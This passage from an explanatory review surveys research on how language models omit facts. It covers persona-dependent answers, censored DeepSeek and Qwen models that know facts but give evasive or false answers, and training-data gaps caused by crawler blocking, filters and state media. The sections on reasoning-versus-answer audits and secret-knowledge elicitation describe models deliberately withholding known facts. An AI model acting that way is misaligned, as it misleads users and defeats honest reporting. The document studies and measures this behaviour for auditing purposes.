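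These percentages are probably too low, because Claude found only 44% of the responses that a majority of three human experts identified as having official framing. The judgment is difficult, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

### Changing the user

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether models give different people different facts. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines, inflation and the death penalty. They repeated each request with 100 user descriptions that varied in age, sex, occupation and other details. Software converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every pair of responses on a topic using cosine similarity:

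similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two vectors. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The models' averages ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral, a small model from Mistral, to 0.91 for xAI's Grok-3. Responses about the job market varied most, and those about the leaders of the G7 countries varied least.

These scores are weak evidence about omission. Banyas and colleagues report no control in which the same user asked twice. There are hundreds of possible facts about the job market and only a few G7 leaders, so a model that ignored the user completely would probably still vary its answers more on jobs. Similarity of meaning is also only a rough measure of whether two answers contain the same facts. Five facts about the drug's successful trials and five about its failures could get a high similarity score because they share a subject and most of their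 vocabulary.

Of 28,500 requests, 1,111 had no valid response after the first round of attempts, and 79% of those concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. On that topic, DeepSeek's V3 model failed to respond to 83 of the 100 users, and Google's Gemma 3 to 76. Banyas and colleagues retried these requests and excluded the few that still failed, so missing responses didn't lower a model's score.

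A check against specific facts is more informative. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) had 12 fictional users ask six models how to quit smoking, and searched the answers for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms. They asked each question five times for each user, which reduces the effect of chance. GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned them in 50% of its answers to teenagers and at least 97% of its answers to everyone else. Both models know about the drugs, so a gap in their knowledge can't explain the omissions.

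Leaving these drugs out is partly appropriate, because US regulators have not approved them for adolescents. But the expert panel that issues US guidelines cites a lack of evidence for this age group rather than known harm, and a teenager might reasonably want to know that the drugs exist.

Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices 4.2 of the seven kinds of fact and experts 2.7. The models may leave out nicotine patches for a retired pharmacist because a pharmacist would probably know about them already, in which case the omission does little harm. The fictional users also differed in smoking history and occupation, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the differences to age or expertise alone.

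Other work suggests that a user's stated identity affects what a model says more than what it knows. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B changed with the user's stated identity, although the model still held the underlying knowledge. When Saeed and Razniewski had models write encyclopedia articles from an assigned political viewpoint, the viewpoint changed which people the articles featured. For the same subject, GPT-5 mini changed almost all of its section headings from one viewpoint to another, while Llama 3.3 70B kept most of them. An instruction to adopt a viewpoint is much stronger than a remark about who is asking, so this experiment shows what a model can leave out rather than what ordinary users experience.

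### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model produced it and then left it out.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to audit DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. For 12 topics, it returned an error or nothing at all. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues computed

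relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the reasoning).

A score of zero means that the model discussed the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's keywords in its answer. This happened for 72 topics, or 11.1% of the total. These answers were mostly about criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 neutral topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires, had a score of zero. This is weak evidence of a difference, because 20 topics with the same 11.1% rate would still produce no zeros about one time in ten. But the sensitive topics also had lower relevance scores overall, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

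The formula counts keywords rather than facts. If a user asks about "the drug trials" and the model's reasoning lists six failures, an answer that praises "the drug trials" without mentioning any failure gets full marks. To compare content, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the answer it wrote with R1's own. For prompts about specific events, V3's answers included the word "transparency" on 52 topics where R1's did not, and the word for "fact" or "evidence" on 58. For broader issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. They note that both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. But these differences may only reflect V3's writing style, and a list of missing words doesn't show which claims R1 left out.

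Good answers also leave out much of the reasoning behind them. A model may consider an accusation, conclude that it is false and leave it out. An auditor therefore has to check that a missing fact is true and relevant before counting the omission as a fault. Comparing the reasoning with the answer also can't detect facts that are missing from both. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this happened with historical topics, where the reasoning and answers matched closely even though about a quarter of the prompts were censored.

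### Testing what censored models know

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used a list of reference facts and tested whether models knew them. They studied two open Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, that often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

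The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and had the larger model answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used 10 to develop their methods and tested the models on the other 90. The results therefore show how the models behave on unusually difficult questions, not how often they generally mislead people about Chinese politics.

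The researchers took their reference facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions accurately. They had it answer each question 20 times, split the answers into individual facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and had another model verify them. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. The facts for a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests included candles and the image of Tank Man. A grading model then marked each fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted in each Qwen answer, much as GAMUT's grader does.

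Several results indicate that the Qwen models know many of the facts they leave out. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models gave some correct answers. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity, using material unrelated to China, could also distinguish many of their truthful answers from untruthful ones.

The strongest evidence came from further training. Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, such as an assistant admitting that its previous answer was deceptive. Before this training, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the reference facts across ten answers to each question. Afterwards, it stated 73%. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the training couldn't have taught the model what happened in Tiananmen Square, and the model must already have encoded most of the facts it added. A few may have been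 lucky guesses. For example, a model could guess that people commemorate an event with candles because many events are commemorated that way. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the gain came from weakening the earlier censorship training rather than from teaching honesty.

The models could also judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, both Qwen models classified it as truthful or untruthful almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased was less reliable. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The test also excluded ambiguous answers, such as those that covered most of the facts but contradicted one, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would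 notice that an otherwise accurate answer had left out an important fact, an error that grading models often miss.

The reference list is limited because it came from a single model. It left out any fact, however important, that GPT-4.1 mini mentioned in fewer than three of its 20 answers. The verification step only removed false facts, so it couldn't restore missing ones. A human rights group's archive or a collection of contemporary news reports would be a useful second source. Chinese topics also suit this method because American developers have no obvious reason to make their models avoid them. On a subject that those developers handle cautiously, GPT-4.1 mini might leave out the same facts as the model under test.

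Even after honesty training, the smaller Qwen model failed to state 27% of the reference facts correctly. It may never have learned them, or it may still have been withholding them, and asking it more questions may not settle which.

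## Checking training data for systematic gaps

When a model doesn't state a fact, an investigator with access to the training data can look for it there. A single missing document may be an accident, so the investigator checks many documents or facts and looks for a pattern in what is missing.

### An audit in four steps

1. Define the population, which is everything the corpus could have contained. It might be every registered trial of a drug, every news outlet in a country or every website in a national registry.
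2. Count how many members of the population appear in the corpus. Software can match web addresses more reliably than facts.
3. Compare the share retained in each group. These shares are s1 and s0 in the selection formula.
4. Check whether content explains the difference, by comparing documents of similar length, age, language and origin.

The result of the fourth step affects the choice of remedy. If unfavorable reports are scarce only because they tend to be longer and a filter dropped many long documents, giving the surviving long reports more weight can restore the balance. If unfavorable reports are scarcer even among reports of the same length, the selection probably depended on the results or on something closely tied to them, and reweighting by length won't correct the gap.

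The list that defines the population has to come from outside the corpus. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured how many websites opt out of AI training. The rate for Slovak sites was 2.9% on a list derived from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text used to train AI, and 4.3% in a random sample from the national registry. Common Crawl obeys opt-outs, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear on its lists. An auditor who relied on the Common Crawl list would have missed about a third of the opt-outs.

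### Open and closed corpora

Anyone can count exactly what an open corpus contains. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent search tools and asked it to find systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. The largest defect was a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages that had passed the corpus's filters and made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The agent wrote each finding as a reusable test, and the full set of tests scans the corpus in under a second. These tests only count pages that are in the corpus, so an auditor needs the text from before filtering to measure what a filter removed.

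The English corpus C4 exists in versions with and without a block list, which removes any page containing certain words. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched both versions for documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They found 447,032 without the block list and 280,604 with it, so the list removed 37% of them, compared with about 8% of all documents. The 37% is rough because software identified the documents. Native speakers who read a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

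Most leading developers publish neither their corpora nor their filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of how the developer filtered harmful text for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. For a closed corpus, an auditor can study an open substitute, run published filters on a fresh sample of the web, or check which sites block the developer's crawler, but these methods can only show that a gap is likely.

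### Which sites block AI crawlers

Reliable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

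In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined which of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Both studies used the same organization's ratings, so neither is an independent check on which outlets are reliable.

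Some sites refuse to send pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file permits. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. The difference in access between the two groups is therefore probably smaller than their robots.txt files indicate, at least for that crawler.

Open corpora have changed in the direction we would expect from these figures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, an English corpus built from Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in a 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 one, though they don't claim that blocking caused the fall. They also found that the share of FineWeb that a language model scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so a general quality score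 can improve while reliable news becomes scarcer.

### Who sets the opt-outs

Web platforms and hosting companies often set a site's opt-out by default, without the owner choosing it. Lawenda examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and matched their robots.txt files with these vendors' templates. Default settings produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a vendor turned the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves.

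A single template from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, produced 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list. Without it, the share of sites opting out would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. Once Lawenda accounted for platforms, the difference between Czech and German opt-out rates shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. A gap that seems to depend on country or subject may therefore come from one company's settings. Because of Shoptet's default, a model probably loses more knowledge of Czech shops than of Czech politics.

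### Why a blocked site may still be in the corpus

The corpus may still contain pages from sites that now block crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), which also compares models trained with and without opted-out sites, explains that Common Crawl checks a site's rules only when it collects a page, so earlier copies stay in the archive. In FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from the same pages.

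Other sites may carry copies of a blocked article or report the same facts. Some publishers license their work to one developer. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so OpenAI's models may learn from articles that competitors lack. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed the files. But in June 2024, journalists reported that Perplexity's crawler had ignored such rules, and the next month 26 reputable news sites withdrew the partial access they had given it.

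For a few models, a site's block on AI crawlers is much better evidence that its text is missing from the training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the open Swiss model Apertus took sites that now block AI crawlers out of all crawls dating back to 2013. English lost more text than other languages, and most of the remaining losses were in widely used European languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the rule, but the rule only removes a publisher's own pages, so copies on other sites may remain.

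### An illustration with the selection formula

The selection formula can show how far blocking might shift the balance of sources. This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any corpus. It uses the published blocking rates for GPTBot as if they were removal rates, and assumes that all outlets publish the same number of pages. Then s1 = 1 − 0.554 = 0.446 for outlets rated high and s0 = 1 − 0.037 = 0.963 for those rated low. If each group originally supplied half the pages on a topic, the share from highly rated outlets becomes

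p' = (0.5 × 0.446) / (0.5 × 0.446 + 0.5 × 0.963) = 0.32.

The table also includes a topic covered mostly by reliable outlets, and a milder case in which half the blocked pages remain in the training data through older crawls, copies or licenses.

| Highly rated share before blocking | All blocked pages disappear | Half of them survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 87% |

Changing the balance of sources doesn't necessarily change the balance of facts. A block removes all of an outlet's stories, favorable and unfavorable. If both groups of outlets reported all ten drug trials, the corpus would still contain every result after losing most of one group. The distortion arises when the missing outlets reported failures that the others ignored, and an auditor can detect this only by counting facts as well as sites.

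### How a neutral filter can remove by content

After collecting pages, developers discard most of them. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured this for DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus. Rule-based cleaning left 13% of the original text, and removing duplicates and low-scoring pages left 2.1%. When so little survives, small differences in removal rates have a large effect on what remains. A filter that removes 97% of one group of pages and 99% of another keeps three times as large a share of the first group.

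Some rules that only count characters or words still end up filtering by subject. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a rule that drops pages on which letters make up less than 80% of the characters. The rule is meant to catch garbled text, but it also removes scientific documents full of formulas, so *CuraWeb* lowers the threshold to 26%. The original rule might also drop a table of drug trial results and keep the manufacturer's press release.

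Quality classifiers are programs that learn from a chosen sample of text, often Wikipedia, and score every page by how closely it resembles that sample. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that they can pick up features unrelated to accuracy, such as length. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses a simpler score, the share of a page's five-character sequences that also occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its developers acknowledge that this gives lower scores to news with many Somali names. A filter using this score could therefore drop a report about local people whom Wikipedia doesn't mention and keep one about famous people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that filters modeled on Wikipedia and similar text favor writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

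Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web sentences that named people. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that each of three filters removed. "Postcolonial" includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
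| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Both quality filters removed more sentences about men than about women, and they removed far more text than the word list did. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filters affect women most is therefore true of the word list but not of the quality filters. The word list multiplies the odds of a sentence naming a Western woman rather than a Western man by 0.958/0.977, or 0.98, while the Reddit-based filter multiplies them by 0.669/0.554, or 1.21. An auditor who checked only the toxicity filters would get the direction of the overall change wrong. The test counted names, so it doesn't show which facts about these people disappeared.

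*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found other differences between groups in 72,659 sentences that at least one of four toxicity filters had flagged. A filter based on a list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is probably not the filters' general error rate.

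Dialect can have a similar effect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Filtering out a dialect may also remove facts, because some events may have few written accounts outside the community that speaks it.

### Filters for small languages

Developers also sort pages by language, which works badly for languages with little text online. Suppose one web page in 10,000 is in a small language, and a program recognizes all of these pages but also mislabels one in 1,000 of the others as being in that language. For every million pages, it selects 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about 9% of the pages it selects are in the right language. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that the problem is worst when a small language resembles a large one.

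A common way to remove mislabeled pages from a small language's corpus is to keep only pages with enough words typical of that language. This raises accuracy but can discard genuine pages that mix languages or use a less common spelling. Some corpora also contain little genuine text to keep. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a group of related dialects, found that web corpora labeled as Lombard consisted almost entirely of noise, other languages and repeated boilerplate. Collections compiled by hand were more accurate, but eastern varieties were virtually absent from them. A model trained on both kinds of corpus would learn little about those varieties, even though no filter had targeted them.

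### State media in web corpora

When a language has few web pages, a government's news outlets can supply a large share of them. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* using WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million after removing duplicates between crawls. They built it by matching web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2 with a database of state media outlets. Using the database's ratings of government control, they sorted the outlets into two groups, editorially controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC).

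State media supplied 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 0.2% in Chinese. Controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, though they may not all have given the Chinese government's account, because the database also classes Radio Free Asia, a US government broadcaster, as controlled. In other languages, a high share of state media can be harmless or even helpful. For example, editorially independent public broadcasters supplied all of the state media pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic.

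In English, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two steps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking crawlers. The explanation fits the page counts and the blocking studies, but checking it against each outlet's past robots.txt files would be a stronger test.

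State media fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rise for controlled outlets from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, and a fall for independent ones from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The corpus therefore lost most of its independent public broadcasting rather than filling up with government-controlled news. Some of the change depends on labels, since the researchers applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, and the database had only just reclassified the US government's broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the controlled share of state media still rises from 33% to 82%.

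A comparison of Russian and Ukrainian controlled outlets shows how uneven coverage can be. In English, the sample contained 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones, and more than 1,100 of 1,476 topics included facts only from the Russian side. In the countries' own languages, 236 of 247 topics included facts from both sides. The Russian outlets' English articles said Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets' said Russia had annexed it.

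Li and colleagues then tested whether retrieving such articles changes a model's answers. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it, and supplied either state media articles or Wikipedia pages. When all the articles came from the country whose language the question was in, the answers shifted toward that country's claims. The shift was strongest with articles written in English for foreign readers. Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent between languages.

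State media articles lowered factual accuracy in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia pages raised it in 7 of 8. But the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, which favored the Wikipedia pages. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were also old by 2026. Because the articles were in the prompt, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the same text in training data. However, Li and colleagues cite work by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state media made models more favorable to the Chinese government.

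## Training models with and without chosen facts

An audit can show that a corpus contains few reports of a drug's failed trials, but not that this shortage caused a model's one-sided answers. The most direct test is to train one model on the full corpus and another on a counterfactual corpus, a copy with only the chosen facts removed. If everything else is the same, any consistent difference between the two models must come from the missing facts. In practice, it is hard to remove a fact completely, and even harder to do so without changing anything else.

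### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers can remove a fact at several levels. A broader cut leaves less of the fact behind but takes more with it.

| Text removed | How the fact can survive | What else goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name both things the fact connects | Spread over two sentences | Very little |
| Documents that name both things | In documents that describe one of them without naming it | Unrelated material in the same documents |
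| Every mention of the subject | In another language, or by inference from related facts | Everything else about the subject, including its name |
| Every document on a topic or from a publisher | In copies, quotations and passing remarks | Knowledge of neighboring topics |

Removal also shortens the corpus, which could harm the model by itself. Researchers can check for this with a random-removal control, a corpus that has lost a similar amount of text but still contains the chosen facts. If A_control and A_removed are the two models' accuracies on those facts, the loss due to the missing facts is

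A_control − A_removed.

Alternatively, researchers can repeat some of the remaining text until both models have trained on the same number of tokens. They can also ask both models about facts that nobody removed. If the model trained without the chosen facts does worse on those questions too, the removal has damaged it more generally.

Training from scratch is the surest way to keep a fact from a model, but it is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a $476,000 computing contract to train a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each full run took about five days on 128 high-end chips. Training an existing model further costs much less, but the model may already have learned the fact.

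Two runs can also differ by chance. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) got different results even when they restarted a model from the same point and trained it on the same text in the same order. They attribute this to noise from splitting the work across many chips. A small difference between a single pair of models may therefore be due to chance rather than to the chosen facts.

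### Removing 500 facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied whether a model that learns a fact in English can state it in Persian, so they had to make sure it didn't learn the fact from Persian text. They compared several levels of removal and included a random-removal control. Their dataset, SIFT, has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations such as place of death or capital city. The subject is known worldwide in 386 of the facts and comes from the Persian-speaking world in the other 114.

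They started with an English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to keep it from forgetting. They repeated this for each version of the Persian corpus. To test a fact, they had the model score five versions of a sentence, such as "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and the same sentence with each of four wrong cities in its place. They took the version with the highest probability, adjusted for length and averaged over five wordings, as the model's answer. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

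| Persian training text | Net text removed | Accuracy, hard wrong answers | Accuracy, random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences naming both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
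| Random sentences removed, chosen facts kept | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

On questions with hard wrong answers, training on the full Persian corpus raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing the sentences that named both subject and object eliminated about a third of that gain, and removing every sentence that named the subject eliminated about two thirds. The random-removal control lost almost as much text as subject removal, but its accuracy did not fall. By the formula above, the missing facts lowered accuracy by 47.2 − 32.4 = 14.8 points. Sampling error on 500 questions is about 2 points, so the drop is far too large to be explained by which facts were in the test. The control has a small advantage, because sentences about the chosen facts make up about 8% more of its text than of the full corpus.

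Removing only the sentences with both names left many facts recoverable. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced them together across sentences. For example, a page might say, "Einstein fell ill in April 1955. He died in a Princeton hospital." Neither sentence contains both names, so the filter keeps them. The results support this explanation. Facts that the model got wrong in English were unlikely to have carried over from it. On these facts, the model scored 32.1% in Persian after training on the full corpus and 30.1% after this removal. Subject removal lowered the score to 24.4%, about the same as for the English-only model.

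Subject removal also deletes the subject's Persian name, so the model may fail because it doesn't recognize the name. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but not the fact. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The researchers suggest that the neutral sentences gave the model a shallow association with the name, or that so much repetitive text harmed its training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing facts rather than missing names.

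Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. After subject removal, the model gave the right answer in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it answered correctly in English, and for 24.4% of those it didn't. On subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, it scored close to the English-only model. Transfer also looked weaker for Persian-related subjects (25.0%) than for worldwide ones (41.5%), but the lower figure is based on only 24 facts.

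Limited transfer is therefore another reason a model's answers may differ between languages, even if nobody trained it to withhold anything. Transfer may be greater in larger models, or between languages that share a script, than it was in this small English-Persian model.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

Oji and colleagues chose hard wrong answers that closely resembled the right one. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, for example, they used other major Iranian cities. They drew the random wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions about the same relation, so a Persian name alone could often be enough to identify the right answer.

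After subject removal, the model scored 42.4% with random wrong answers and 32.4% with hard ones. A researcher who used only the random ones would overestimate how many facts had survived. Even the English-only model chose the right option for 44% of the Persian-related facts that it knew in English. The comparison between corpora depends less on the choice of wrong answers than the scores do, because subject removal took away about two thirds of the gain from Persian training with either kind.

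Testing a model with hard wrong answer choices still doesn't show whether it has come to believe something else. Nothing in the remaining Persian text supports the claim that Einstein died in Berlin.

### Repeating a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided a full training run by repeating a small part of one. They used the open OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers published the training text in order and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The researchers looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They then replaced relevant documents in the text just before that checkpoint and retrained the model on that stretch.

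Replacing the documents that named both things in a fact, such as Paris and France (0.5–4.7% of the documents), lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either one (17–44% of the documents) stopped the models from learning the chosen facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the models hadn't become worse in general.

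Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the narrower removal had only a partial effect because the models had also learned from earlier text, or had linked the two names through other documents. Earlier text can't fully explain this, since the broader removal left it in place and still suppressed learning. Documents that name only one of the two things must also contribute.

The reverse experiment was only partly successful too. The researchers took documents that named both things from the next stretch of training and moved them earlier, to see whether the models would learn the facts sooner. Accuracy rose but never reached 100%, although the original models had learned all of these facts by the following checkpoint. Other documents in that later stretch probably helped the original models. Also, only a fraction of the documents with both names contained enough information to answer the question.

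For school science and general knowledge questions, many of which can't be reduced to a pair of names, the researchers used a keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question and replaced those. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model and the test, but stayed well above the baseline. Replacing 2,000 documents per question made little further difference in early trials. Much of the text from which the models learned these facts may therefore have looked nothing like the questions.

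These experiments also show why repeated runs matter. The researchers chose questions that the original models answered correctly, but models retrained on the same unaltered text got only 78–90% of them right. Without those repeats, the researchers would have blamed the missing documents for wrong answers that occur even when nothing is removed.

### Removing publishers that opt out

Researchers can also remove whole publishers from a corpus. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with and without sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. Those sites supplied 8% of the corpus. The model trained with them averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained without those sites and without 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

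The researchers attribute this result to other sites repeating the same information. They counted documents that shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the corpus without opted-out sites, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

The researchers did find that the model trained without opted-out sites was worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models. When they added medical sites back near the end of a longer training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about medical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on claims about public health and science. The same change had little effect in the shorter run.

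On 1,000 questions drawn from *New York Times* articles, the model trained with the opted-out sites scored 28.9% and the model trained without them scored 27.5%. This difference could easily be chance, since the researchers trained only one model per corpus. On a general test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the model trained without the opted-out sites did better by more than five points. Nothing about those sites explains that gap, so it is probably noise, and the smaller differences may be too.

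These benchmarks would probably have missed selective distortion. Most of the general tests cover common sense, school science and reading, where the right answers don't depend on a newspaper's account of a dispute. The test of temporal knowledge relies on Wikipedia, which stays in the training data when publishers opt out.

The most relevant questions came from PolitiFact, which rates political claims. A model that had lost one side's reporting might accept more of the other side's false claims. But the benchmark counts all errors alike, so a model's score would stay the same if it made ten more errors that favored one party and ten fewer that favored the other. Sorting the existing errors by the side they favor would be an easy way to look for such a shift. The experiment is good evidence that opt-outs did little harm to general knowledge in early 2025, but almost no evidence about whether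 they made models more one-sided.

### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar test

A filter that removes a topic may also remove quizzes and exams about it. The model may then fail a multiple-choice test because it has had less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless questions on related subjects to check for this after filtering out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

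Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that all models trained on 550 billion tokens. Accuracy on the full test fell from 53% to 40%.

Models could answer some of that test's questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. On the other 868 questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 43% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the filtered models had to score each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed their scores on subjects outside biology.

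To test for unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues gave two models extra training on nearly 99,000 documents in that format, after removing any that might teach the biology that had been filtered out. One was the unfiltered model, and the other had a slightly milder filter in the last stage of training.

| Accuracy on the 868 questions | Before practice | After practice |
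|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered model | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Both models improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered model should have caught up if it had only lacked practice, so lack of knowledge better explains the gap. The same check would be useful in any experiment that removes a large share of the text on a subject.

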